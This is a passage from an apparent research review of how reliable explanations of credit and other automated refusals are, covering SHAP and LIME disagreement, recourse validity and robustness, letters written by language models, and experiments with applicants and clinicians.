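In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a model on 32,581 loan applications by combining four boosted tree models with a neural network. They then ranked its 17 inputs by average importance, using SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs, compared with about six expected for two random lists of ten. The rank correlation among those eight inputs was weak, at 0.43, and could easily have arisen by chance. The two top-three lists shared one input.

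LIME ranked owning a home outright first, whereas SHAP ranked it eleventh. This may be partly because LIME can give a large coefficient to a characteristic that few applicants have, but the average SHAP value for that characteristic may be small because it makes little difference to most people's scores.

Pratama and Tseng had planned to average the two sets of values, hoping that errors peculiar to one method would cancel out. They concluded that averaging two rankings that disagree on order produces a third ranking that does not represent a consensus. An institution would do better to decide which question the letter should answer and choose a method that fits it. For an applicant who wants to know why they fell short of approval, a comparison with a reference profile fits the question better than a slope.

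### Models that reach the same decision

Reasons can also differ because the models differ. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, on each of 24 public datasets from areas including credit, healthcare and criminal justice. The comparison covered only the cases in which all five models made the same prediction, about 68 per cent. Thackshanaramana scored each pair of models by the rank correlation between their SHAP values, which is 1 if both sets of values rank the inputs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

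Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 per cent had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The two models' top three inputs, which are the most likely to appear in a notice, differed in 77 per cent of comparisons and had none in common in 8 per cent.

The explanation offered for this gap is that trees can represent interactions and linear models cannot. If a high debt ratio matters only for people with low incomes, a tree can learn that rule directly. A linear model has to give debt the same weight for every applicant, although both models may still refuse the same person.

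Several features of the study make the result less clear-cut than it appears:

- The models agreed on the yes-or-no prediction but not necessarily on the probability, so one might have put an applicant just over the line and another far beyond it.
- The logistic regression was less accurate, at 79 per cent on average against about 82 per cent for the others.
- With LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, so its size depends heavily on the explanation method.

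Thackshanaramana ran a follow-up experiment to rule out random variation in training as the cause. It retrained XGBoost, a popular boosted tree model, on the same data with different random seeds and found a correlation of 1 between the explanations. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. The experiment therefore does not show that retraining leaves explanations unchanged, and the 77-dataset survey found many reversals among retrained boosted models. Neural networks also disagreed with one another, and 34 per cent of neural pairs had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 10 per cent of tree pairs.

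The consequences for an auditor are clearest in US census data, where the models predicted whether someone has a high income. For 200 people who received the same prediction from both models, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for "sex" among the main reasons would find it only for the logistic regression. But the relationship field records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so XGBoost could also have used information about sex.

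In the credit data that Pratama and Tseng used, a previous default was among the strongest inputs in a logistic regression but ranked sixteenth of 17 in their combined model. They attribute the low rank to the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects credit history. A notice based on the combined model would therefore mention the grade and rarely the default. If the default was recorded by mistake, the applicant would have little reason to check it, even though the notice accurately described the model.

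When models disagree, a lender's choice of model also determines which reasons its applicants receive, although the disagreement does not prove an error. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations across several models that make the same prediction, and treating the reasons as unreliable if the average is below 0.5. When the average was above 0.7, a further model agreed 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets used to test them. A low score would show only that the reasons differ between models, so the notice could still be accurate for the model in use.

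### Small changes in the data

An applicant's recorded income may be rounded or slightly out of date. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) simulated such errors by adding random noise of about 3 per cent to numerical inputs and recomputing SHAP values for tree-based models. Their stability score is 1 if the SHAP values stay the same and falls towards 0 as the changes approach the size of the original SHAP values. The score gives more weight to the most influential inputs.

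Explanations in the German credit data were fairly stable, with average scores between 0.89 and 0.97. In a dataset on employee resignations, average scores ran from 0.70 to 0.96. The lowest average came from a model trained with extra synthetic examples of people who left, a common remedy when one outcome is rare. Adding them slightly improved the model's accuracy but cut its average stability from 0.94 to 0.70, and some employees' explanations scored 0.

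Like the straight-line distance, the score measures the size of the changes, so it can stay high when two nearly equal reasons swap places. The employment data are also a weak guide to hiring, because IBM made up the records as sample data and predicting resignation is different from predicting suitability for a job. Văduva and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that post-hoc explanations can be manipulated, deliberately or inadvertently, so that they mislead.

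### Tools built for lenders

The test closest to lending practice is reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the test with researchers at Stanford. Seven technology companies applied their explanation tools to the same credit models, and the researchers added open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and a method that shuffles one input at a time. A major credit bureau supplied records with 652 inputs on a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression with 44 inputs to boosted trees and neural networks that used hundreds.

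Blattner and colleagues judged the tools by three standards. Fidelity meant reliably identifying inputs related to the model's decision. Consistency meant that different tools identified the same inputs. Usability meant providing information that helped someone with a task, such as a refused applicant trying to improve their chances or a lender trying to meet a legal requirement. Tools can meet one standard and fail another, since tools that all make the same mistake are consistent but not faithful, and a faithful explanation may identify something the applicant cannot change.

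Some tools identified relevant information about the models, both for refusal notices and for the other legal purposes tested. No single tool was best across all tasks, and Blattner and colleagues concluded that much depends on the choices people make when they set up and monitor a tool. These findings are more encouraging than the results from reruns, but the two are compatible, because a tool can identify inputs that matter to a decision and still rank them differently when it is run again.

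Vendors present the evidence more confidently. Zest AI, which sells credit models to lenders and took part in the evaluation, calls Shapley's methods "the only defensible way to explain how ML models make decisions" in *Model Explainability* (2025). It quotes the evaluation's first edition (2022), which found that the tools with high fidelity all used a version of SHAP. By the company's own account, however, LIME and some other uses of Shapley-based methods did not do well. A lender therefore cannot assume that a product is accurate because it uses SHAP. The lender also cannot tell from the published results how Zest AI's tool performed, because Blattner and colleagues concealed which company produced which result.

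Zest AI also reports its own test on a real credit model. For each stated reason, it replaces the applicant's values with those of approved borrowers and rescores the application. The reason counts as valid if the score improves and the reason drops out of the list. For recent delinquencies, the score improved by 28 per cent on average and the reason fell 13 places. The other seven reasons gave similar results, with improvements of 15 to 53 per cent.

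This test can show that the stated reasons mattered, but not that they were the main ones. In the example by Shanklin and colleagues, a notice listed delinquency and inquiries, although correcting high utilization would have helped more. Both stated reasons would have passed Zest AI's test, because correcting either one improves the score and removes that reason from the list. A stricter test would also correct the reasons left off the notice and check whether any of them made a bigger difference. The company reports averages for one model, but not how many individual reasons failed.

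Zest AI fairly criticizes the joint evaluation for testing single inputs, since lenders usually group related inputs into one reason. Grouping, as with salary and bonus in the simulation by Caraker and colleagues, can make the stated reasons more stable, but it leaves the applicant to find out which figure is wrong.

### Reasons written by language models

A letter can be wrong even when the attributions behind it are sound. Van den Bulck and colleagues found false statements in some letters that a language model wrote from SHAP values. Two credit studies from 2026 help show where such errors arise.

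In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on loans from Lending Club. In the easier task, each language model received a ranking of the 24 inputs and had to return it unchanged. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, which changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". But the outputs were lists of names, so the task did not test whether a language model can describe each input's effect correctly in a letter.

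In the harder task, the language models saw an applicant's data, the loan's outcome and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four main reasons without seeing the attributions. For a boosted tree model, they found between 10 and 23 per cent of the four inputs that SHAP ranked highest. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would find about 17 per cent. When given two worked examples, the language models found between 20 and 38 per cent.

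Newer language models may do better, but they would lack the same information. As the comparison of tree and linear models shows, two credit models can make the same prediction about the same person for different reasons, and those reasons cannot be determined from the applicant's data and the predicted probability. A language model asked to explain a refusal from these alone can only cite factors that usually matter in lending. Geng and colleagues sensibly recommend using language models to present attributions rather than replace them.

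Errors can also arise when attributions are presented as text. Pratama and Tseng gave phi-2, a small language model released in 2023, the leading attributions for an applicant who had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94 per cent chance of default. Phi-2 produced fluent text that correctly described the risk as high, but it listed the applicant's age, income and plan for the loan as reasons, when all three reduced the risk according to the attributions. It omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest reason. An applicant who relied on this text might defend their income or change their plans instead of taking the obvious step of asking for a smaller loan.

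Pratama and Tseng suspect that phi-2's general assumptions about borrowers overrode the figures it received. They examined only one text, so the case shows that careful instructions do not guarantee a correct letter, but not how often letters are wrong.

They also report that the direction of income's effect was "close to a coin flip". Across 100 applicants, the more common direction accounted for only 53 per cent of cases. This figure compares different people, not repeated runs for one person, and much of the variation may be legitimate. Even in a model where more income always helps, income counts against people who earn less than average when SHAP values are measured against the average. A split near half would therefore be unsurprising even if every explanation were stable. Still, because the direction varies, a language model cannot use one general statement about income for every applicant.

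Software would have caught the faulty text by checking that every input named in the letter was among those supplied, that each stated direction matched the attribution, and that the letter included the largest reason. Pratama and Tseng recommend using a fixed template whenever a letter fails these checks. The checks compare the letter only with the attributions, so they would not detect a problem in the attributions themselves.

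### From public data to real lenders

Most of these experiments reuse a few public datasets. The German credit records date from the 1970s, and the Lending Club loans that Geng and colleagues used were issued between 2007 and 2011. Researchers can repeat one another's work with such data, but they cannot learn from it what reference profile a lender uses, how it groups its reasons or whether it computes SHAP values exactly.

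Explanations of real systems could be more or less stable. The models that companies built for Blattner and colleagues show how much practice can vary. One company removed 255 duplicate inputs and 73 highly correlated ones, and restricted most of the rest so that each could move the score in only one direction. Another used 1,306 inputs, 962 of them generated by software. The first model would probably give more stable reasons because it had fewer correlated inputs, yet the companies' models predicted default about equally well. These models were still built for research, and the credit bureau had hidden the descriptions of some inputs from the companies.

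A lender could find out how stable its own notices are without waiting for better public data. It has the model, the reference profile and the files of the applicants it refused, so it could rerun its method on a sample of those files and count how many applicants would have received different reasons.

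## Experiments on models: whether following the explanation changes the decision

The main reason given for a refusal may be the same on every run, and may be faithful to the model, but still offer the applicant no recourse. For example, a letter may cite recent credit inquiries when the model would reject the applicant even with none. Researchers can test for this without involving applicants by changing the inputs cited in the letter, rescoring the application and checking whether the decision changes.

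### Responsiveness scores

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, ran this test on refusal notices of the kind that lenders produce with SHAP or LIME. They define an input's responsiveness score as the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Here x is the applicant's data, f is the model, and Aⱼ(x) is the set of feasible changes to input j, together with any changes to other inputs that must follow from them. A score of 0 means no feasible change to input j alone would get the applicant approved, and a score of 1 means every feasible change would.

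A person first specifies which changes are feasible. For example, applicants cannot choose their age, and their account history cannot grow by two years unless they also get two years older. Software then lists every set of input values the applicant could reach by changing one input, or a random sample if there are too many, and obtains the model's decision for each. The method needs only these decisions from the model, so it works with any kind of model.

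In one example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or none would lead to approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0.

The score counts all feasible changes equally, so 2/3 is not this person's chance of success. In their experiments, Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. They counted a change as feasible even if a particular applicant could never have made it, so the results overstate applicants' chances of recourse.

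### Reasons without recourse

The experiments used the German credit data, Give Me Some Credit, and HELOC, a set of home equity credit records released by the scoring company FICO. Cheon and colleagues grouped each input's values into a limited number of categories so they could check every feasible change. For each person the model refused, they wrote a notice listing the four inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores.

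| Data and model | Refused people whom no change would help | Refused people whom one change would help | SHAP notices in which no input would work alone | LIME notices in which no input would work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22% | 41% | 77% | 93% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 53% | 25% | 82% | 93% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7% | 74% | 100% | 92% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 12% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
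| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 16% | 72% | 47% | 66% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 12% | 76% | 43% | 42% |

Everyone else needed to change two or more inputs together. The last two columns count these people's notices as failures even if they listed the right combination. It is fairer to judge SHAP and LIME only on people whom one change would help. With logistic regression on HELOC, SHAP identified a suitable input for about 55 per cent of them and LIME for about 18 per cent. On the German data, a suitable input existed for three-quarters of the people refused, but SHAP never identified one.

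Some notices fail because the highest SHAP scores often go to inputs that nobody can change. In the German data, Cheon and colleagues treated only 9 of the 36 inputs as changeable. When they removed the others from the SHAP lists, 35 per cent of notices named at least one input that would reverse the decision if changed alone. On HELOC, the same filter raised the share only from 23 to 30 per cent, so most of the failures there had another cause. A large SHAP value measures distance from a reference group, and closing that distance may not change the decision.

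People whom no change would help still received four reasons. One SHAP notice listed the average age of the person's accounts and the burden of their revolving debt, as if improving these could lead to approval. The share of refused people in this position depends heavily on the model. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it was 16 per cent under logistic regression but 0.2 per cent under a random forest. A lender could check this figure before choosing a model.

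Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who have no recourse and alerting developers or regulators instead. US lenders could not do this, because the law entitles every refused applicant to reasons. Withholding explanations would also deprive people of information they may need to find an error. A list of responsive inputs could not replace the principal reasons either, because the easiest input to act on may have counted for little in the refusal. But a lender could give the principal reasons and say which of them, if any, the applicant could change to get approved.

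The applicant also needs to know how much to change a factor, and sometimes in which direction. Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on Give Me Some Credit again, this time with exact amounts. One applicant was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 per cent, rejected them at 55 per cent and approved them again below about 50 per cent. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7 per cent of notices contained even one reason for which a change in the expected direction would lead to approval at every value beyond some threshold. A lender can prevent such results by restricting the model so that more income never lowers the score.

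### When each of several reasons is enough for refusal

A refusal letter can give a true reason but leave out another that would have led to refusal by itself. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in explanations that language models write about fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home. Under federal rules, either fact bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, gave the assets as the reason and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

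Arunkumar V counts an explanation as valid if some change to the facts it names would reverse the decision without altering what the person asked for. The explanation must therefore name at least one fact from every reason that would be enough for refusal. An explanation that gives only one true reason is valid only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. The same problem arises in the variant by Shanklin and colleagues, where either a short credit history or high utilization triggers the full penalty, so correcting only one of them leaves the full penalty in place.

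Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that give an exact decision for any combination of facts. Three sets concern US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, addressing only one reason for refusal was not enough to change the decision in at least 95 per cent of cases where two or more applied. These figures count every possible combination of facts once, so they do not show how many real applicants have several reasons for refusal.

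Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. With the default instruction, which asked for a short note for an audit log, the five frontier models gave valid explanations for 92 to 99 per cent of the refusals that had several reasons. The smallest open models did so for 23 to 70 per cent. Having four open models reason through the problem before answering raised their share of valid explanations from 40–77 per cent to 89–99 per cent.

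Reasoning helped less when there were more reasons for refusal. With four or more independent reasons, the four open models gave valid explanations in 62 to 94 per cent of cases even with reasoning switched on, and the frontier models averaged 84 per cent. A high effort setting helped some frontier models. On these hardest cases, it raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate from 76 to 93 per cent, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 76 to 78 per cent.

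Checking that an explanation's reasons are true does not show whether following it would change the decision. When a valid explanation was paired with an invalid one, testing whether each cited a true reason identified the valid one about half the time, no better than chance. GPT-6 Luna, acting as a judge, ranked such pairs correctly 62 per cent of the time when asked whether the reasons were correct, and 97 per cent when asked whether acting on them would work. An institution that reviews its letters only for accuracy would therefore approve many that lead people to a second refusal.

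Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the scores of the 14 weaker open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. In a test on three small models, asking what the person should change made almost no difference. The same three models averaged 95 per cent when given the rule program's complete list of reasons. An agency that applies fixed rules already has that list, so it has little reason to have a language model work it out.

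A valid explanation may still give bad advice, because it can name the right facts but suggest the wrong change to them. Thirteen models also wrote directly to the applicant, and software then made exactly the changes the models proposed. Depending on the model, 37 to 95 per cent of the explanations counted as valid, but the advice worked in 8 to 56 per cent of cases.

Credit scores usually add up the effects of many factors, so the problem may be less common in lending than in benefits. But lenders combine scores with fixed rules, such as a bar on applicants with a past bankruptcy, and an applicant who fails on both the score and a rule needs to be told about both.

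### Whether advice survives a new model

Advice that would get an applicant approved today may fail if the model changes before they reapply. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) made the first study of this problem in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They updated models with corrected data, later data and data from other places, and found that each kind of update could invalidate earlier recommendations. They also proved a trade-off between how much change a recommendation requires and the risk that an update will invalidate it. A search for the smallest change stops just past the approval threshold, where a slight shift in the model can reverse the approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that recommendations could fail even when a model was refitted to the same data, though less often if the recommended profile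 resembled real records.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, responded with a method called ROAR. It assumes that the model's weights may move by a limited amount and looks for a change that would still reverse the decision after the worst such movement. Under the earlier lending rule, score = 2 × income − debt ratio with a pass mark of 4, the applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt ratio of 40 per cent needs an income of $40,000. If the weight on income might fall to 1.8, the safe target is about $44,500. If the weight on debt might also rise to 1.2, the target is about $48,900, which nearly doubles the rise in income the applicant needs.

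A lender that expects only one of the model's weights to change can set applicants a lower target. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) applies this idea by limiting the combined change in all the weights. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that such a limit can reduce how much applicants must change.

Robust advice can require very large changes. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that ROAR's recommendations for linear models changed at least half of a person's inputs and could be up to 30 times as far from the person's original inputs as those of the paper's own method. The comparison is not quite fair, because the paper's method guards against people carrying out advice imprecisely, which is a different risk from the one ROAR addresses. For one neural network, however, the average change ROAR recommended was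 larger than the distance between the two most different people in the dataset.

In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) measured how much harder it is for refused applicants to satisfy many equally accurate models than to satisfy one. In the German credit data, Jabbari let each refused applicant change their inputs by a total distance of up to 2 standard deviations. On average, a single linear model would approve 92.5 per cent of applicants within that limit, but only 57.2 per cent had one change that all 24 models in the set would accept. Most of the others faced at least one model that they could not satisfy with any change within the limit. Even with a separate change for each model, only 64.4 per cent could satisfy all 24, so conflicting advice explains little of the difference. When the limit rose to 5 standard deviations, Jabbari's method found a change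 acceptable to all 24 models for 99.7 per cent of applicants.

The 57.2 per cent is the share of applicants who could have received a guarantee covering all 24 models. Each applicant will face only one future model, so the figure does not measure the chance that ordinary advice works. The guarantee covers only the models in the set. Jabbari tested the advice on 50 further linear models, and at the lower limit the share of applicants whom every model accepted fell from 57 to 35.5 per cent. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the advice worked on all 24 original models for every applicant, but no applicant had advice that worked on all 50 new ones. An older method, designed to work across a whole region of similar linear models, succeeded for 99 per cent.

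Robust advice may also be harder for some groups to follow. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the gap in success rates between people under 40 and people aged 40 or over was 37 percentage points at one limit and 20 points when Jabbari doubled that limit. In criminal justice data, the gap between women and men widened from 7 to 16.5 points as the limit rose. The uncertainty around these estimates is often large.

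### Acceptance and improvement

A lender could spare applicants this uncertainty by promising to approve anyone who follows its advice before a certain date. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) explain in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that the lender may not want to make this promise because, if the advice raises the score without making the applicant more likely to repay, it would have to approve people it ought to refuse.

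Acceptance means a change in the model's decision, while improvement means a change in the real outcome. For example, a hospital might use a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Because the model relies partly on symptoms, a visitor with a cough can get in by taking cough drops. This doesn't change the risk of infection, because a cough is an effect of infection, not a cause. Getting vaccinated does reduce the risk.

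Credit data contain similar inputs. The German data, for example, include whether the applicant has a telephone. If a telephone predicts repayment only because people with stable finances tend to have one, buying one may raise the score but will not help anyone repay. A counterfactual search cannot separate inputs that affect repayment from inputs that only predict it, because it uses only the model. Causal recourse methods account for how changing one input affects the others, but they are still designed to find changes that lead to acceptance, whether or not those changes help the applicant repay.

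König and colleagues propose recommending the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where x is the applicant's data before acting, Y = 1 means the good outcome, such as repayment, and γ is the confidence required. The term do(a) refers to what happens if the applicant makes the change, which may differ from what the data show about people who were already in that position. An accurate model should then accept the applicant whether or not the lender has retrained it. The same group had already argued in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that advice which changes only the prediction may not survive a refit.

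Recourse aimed at improvement requires knowing what causes repayment, but a lender's records mostly show what correlates with it. Improvement is also the wrong aim for an applicant who would have repaid but whom the model refused by mistake. That applicant needs to be accepted, and contesting the decision is a more direct way to achieve this. König and colleagues acknowledge that fooling a model may be justified if the model does something morally questionable.

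### When many applicants follow the advice

Advice to change an effect of what the model predicts becomes less reliable as more people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens candidates for software jobs partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, so the retrained model ignores it and rejects the people who took the advice.

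König and colleagues retrained models on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed recommendations. On college data, where the model predicts first-year grades, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80 per cent when the advice came from counterfactuals or causal recourse, but did not fall when the advice targeted improvement. The drop was this large partly because the researchers made effects easier to change than causes, which steered the first two methods towards effects.

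Advice that genuinely improves applicants' qualifications can also fail to change the decision. In another hiring example, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55 per cent of these are qualified. Among the rest, GitHub activity reveals exactly who is qualified, and the company rejects those who are not. It advises them to get a degree, which makes 18 per cent of them qualified. The model cannot distinguish these new graduates from the others, but a smaller share of them are qualified. Once the new graduates supply 20 per cent of the training data, only about 43 per cent of all graduates in it are qualified, and the retrained model rejects every graduate. König and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under some common assumptions about how the data arise, provided the advice never targets effects.

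*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) examines how recourse affects a lender's mistakes, which are loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and refuses 100 people whose chance is 10 per cent. Ten would have repaid, so the lender makes 10 mistakes. The lender then tells all 100 how to reach the threshold, and all of them follow the advice and are approved. If this raises their chance of repaying to 50 per cent, 50 default. If it changes only their recorded data, their chance stays at 10 per cent and 90 default.

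In general, let p be the average chance of repayment among the refused people who follow the advice, measured before they follow it. The number of mistakes per person rises by ½ − p if their chance of repayment improves to match their new data, and by 1 − 2p if it stays the same. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and should not be widely adopted in its current form.

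That seems too strong for people whose prospects do improve. In the example, mistakes rise from 10 to 50, but the number of people able to repay also rises from 10 to 50. A 50 per cent threshold would be justified if a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, and in that case the lender breaks even on the new loans. Fifty borrowers repay and the other 50 default. Whether that is a good outcome depends on how badly default harms those 50, which a count of mistakes doesn't measure.

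The result also requires that the lender be fairly accurate about the people it refuses, so that most of them would have defaulted, and that the advice take them only as far as the threshold. If advice raised all 100 people to a 95 per cent chance of repaying, mistakes would fall from 10 to 5. Mistakes can also fall when the threshold is stricter. If the lender requires a 75 per cent chance and refuses 100 people who each have a 40 per cent chance, advice that actually raises them to the threshold cuts mistakes from 40 to 25, although defaults rise from none to 25.

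In experiments on census data, where the models predict whether someone has a high income, recourse usually increased mistakes, for example from 16 to 38 per cent for one neural network. There were also exceptions. With boosted trees and the counterfactual search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, for example, mistakes fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Fokkema and colleagues had to estimate these outcomes with a separate model, because no dataset records what happened to people after they followed such advice. Their results for Give Me Some Credit varied too much to show a clear direction.

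A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its requirements in advance. If applicants can gain up to one point by acting on the advice, the lender can raise the pass mark from 4 to 5 and still lend to the same people. Those who originally scored between 4 and 5 now have to make changes to get a loan they would otherwise have received straight away. The lender has fewer defaults if these changes make them more likely to repay, but nobody benefits if the changes affect only their recorded data.

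## Experiments with people: applicants and reviewers

Tests of recourse that use models instead of people usually assume that applicants follow the advice exactly. Real applicants may misread a letter, ignore it or follow it when another route would suit them better. Reviewers may read an explanation and still approve a bad decision. Experiments with people can measure these effects, but many record only whether participants liked or trusted an explanation, which may not reflect how well they used it.

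### Advice that does not fit the applicant's life

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos ran three online experiments, each with about 100 participants, to measure how well people used different explanations to plan a new application. Participants played career counsellors for students an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a logistic regression determined who was accepted. Participants could recommend up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star to a skill. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible because the student risked eviction. Neither the model nor the explanations accounted for the timetable or the risk of eviction.

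In the first experiment, some letters gave a counterfactual, a set of star ratings that would have led the employer to accept the student. Others ranked the three most important skills, much like a list of principal reasons. With some timetables, the student could complete the recommended courses in two semesters. With others, the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters, although a different combination would have worked in two. Every participant saw both kinds of letter and both kinds of timetable.

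Participants got about the same share of students accepted with either letter. But when the timetable did not suit the counterfactual's advice, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the ranked list. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so about nine in ten took three semesters with the counterfactual, compared with about half with the list. The effect size was r = 0.61, where 0.5 counts as large. Most participants simply followed the counterfactual. When the timetable did suit its advice, they were slightly faster with the counterfactual, averaging 2.00 semesters against 2.08 with the list.

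The other two experiments compared the ranked list with a bar chart of each skill's importance, similar to a feature attribution, and with a pair of counterfactuals.

| Explanation compared with the ranked list | Students accepted (with the list) | Average semesters when the timetable did not suit the advice (with the list) | Participants who preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (77.2%) | 2.90 (2.47) | 74% |
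| Attribution bars | 81.0% (79.2%) | 2.62 (2.52) | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (72.3%) | 2.95 (2.36) | 75% |

With two counterfactuals, clearly more students were accepted than with the list (r = 0.51), but plans were much slower when neither counterfactual suited the timetable (r = 0.75). When one did, participants usually found it, and their plans took 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with the list. The attribution bars made plans slightly slower (r = 0.27). Some participants said they concentrated on the top skill because its bar was long.

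Upadhyay and colleagues consider time the better measure of success, because real applicants always have circumstances that the lender or employer doesn't know about. But the averages for time leave out failed plans, and for many applicants a second refusal is worse than a delay. The payments in the experiment also favoured speed. Participants earned a bonus of five cents if a two-semester plan succeeded and one cent if a three-semester plan did, so a quick plan paid more on average if it had more than a one in five chance of working. A borrower whose credit record suffers with each application might reasonably prefer the slower, safer plan.

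The ranked lists were also more useful than many real refusal notices. They ranked skills by their weight in the model, so an extra star helped most in the top skill. A US lender may instead rank factors by how far the applicant falls short of a comparison group, which may not put the most useful change first. The experiments therefore support telling applicants which changes would help most, but they do not show that existing notices work as well as counterfactuals.

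About three-quarters of participants preferred the counterfactual to the ranked list in every experiment, even though the list led to faster plans when the timetable was awkward. Those who preferred counterfactuals liked their exact figures, while those who preferred the list said it left them more choice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gives one reason why preferences can be a poor guide. In a study with 11 participants, ten found explanations by example easier to understand than explanations based on a general rule, and nine said they trusted the examples more. Several said the rule-based explanations forced them to think more, and with these explanations participants examined the recommendation more closely before deciding. A company that chose its letters by customer preference could therefore end up with the kind that people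 think about least.

### Whether people consider the process fair

A right to appeal may do more than an explanation to make people consider a refusal fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan a bank had refused. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the model had low confidence, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. The explanation gave the weight of each piece of information and described changes that would have led to approval.

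Participants rated the fairness of the information Kim received, of the procedure and of the process overall, on scales from −3 to 3. The explanation improved ratings of the information, accounting for 22 per cent of the variation that the other factors did not explain. A right to appeal improved ratings of the procedure, with an equivalent figure of 14 per cent. It made no detectable difference whether the appeal let Kim submit new information or had a different person decide again. The employee's check had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure. Ratings of overall fairness depended more on ratings of the procedure (regression coefficient 0.87) than on ratings of the information (0.27).

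The right to appeal improved ratings by about the same amount whether or not the bank had explained its decision. Without an explanation, Kim would have had little to argue with, so participants may have valued having an appeal more than the chance of winning it. Still, they did not think an appeal gave Kim much power. Their average ratings of Kim's voice in the process and influence over the outcome stayed below zero in every version.

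Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people which two of five explanations would best help someone contest a refusal. A combination of attributions and counterfactuals received 29 per cent of the choices, and the others received 15 to 21 per cent each. When asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 named the factors or their weights, and 10 named the use of AI.

All these results concern participants' perceptions. Nobody filed an appeal, and participants could not check whether the explanation was accurate. A bank might therefore raise its fairness ratings with an explanation chosen because it gave applicants nothing to challenge. To measure contestation, researchers would have to plant an error, such as a wrong income figure, and count how many participants found it and got a reviewer to correct it.

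### Clinicians who see biased predictions

The main danger for reviewers is over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. An explanation should reduce this by showing when the output rests on poor reasons, but it could also make bad advice more convincing. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust this can create.

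Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased models in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without a model, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73 per cent, and six with a model's predictions. The predictions were standard for three of these six patients and systematically biased for the other three.

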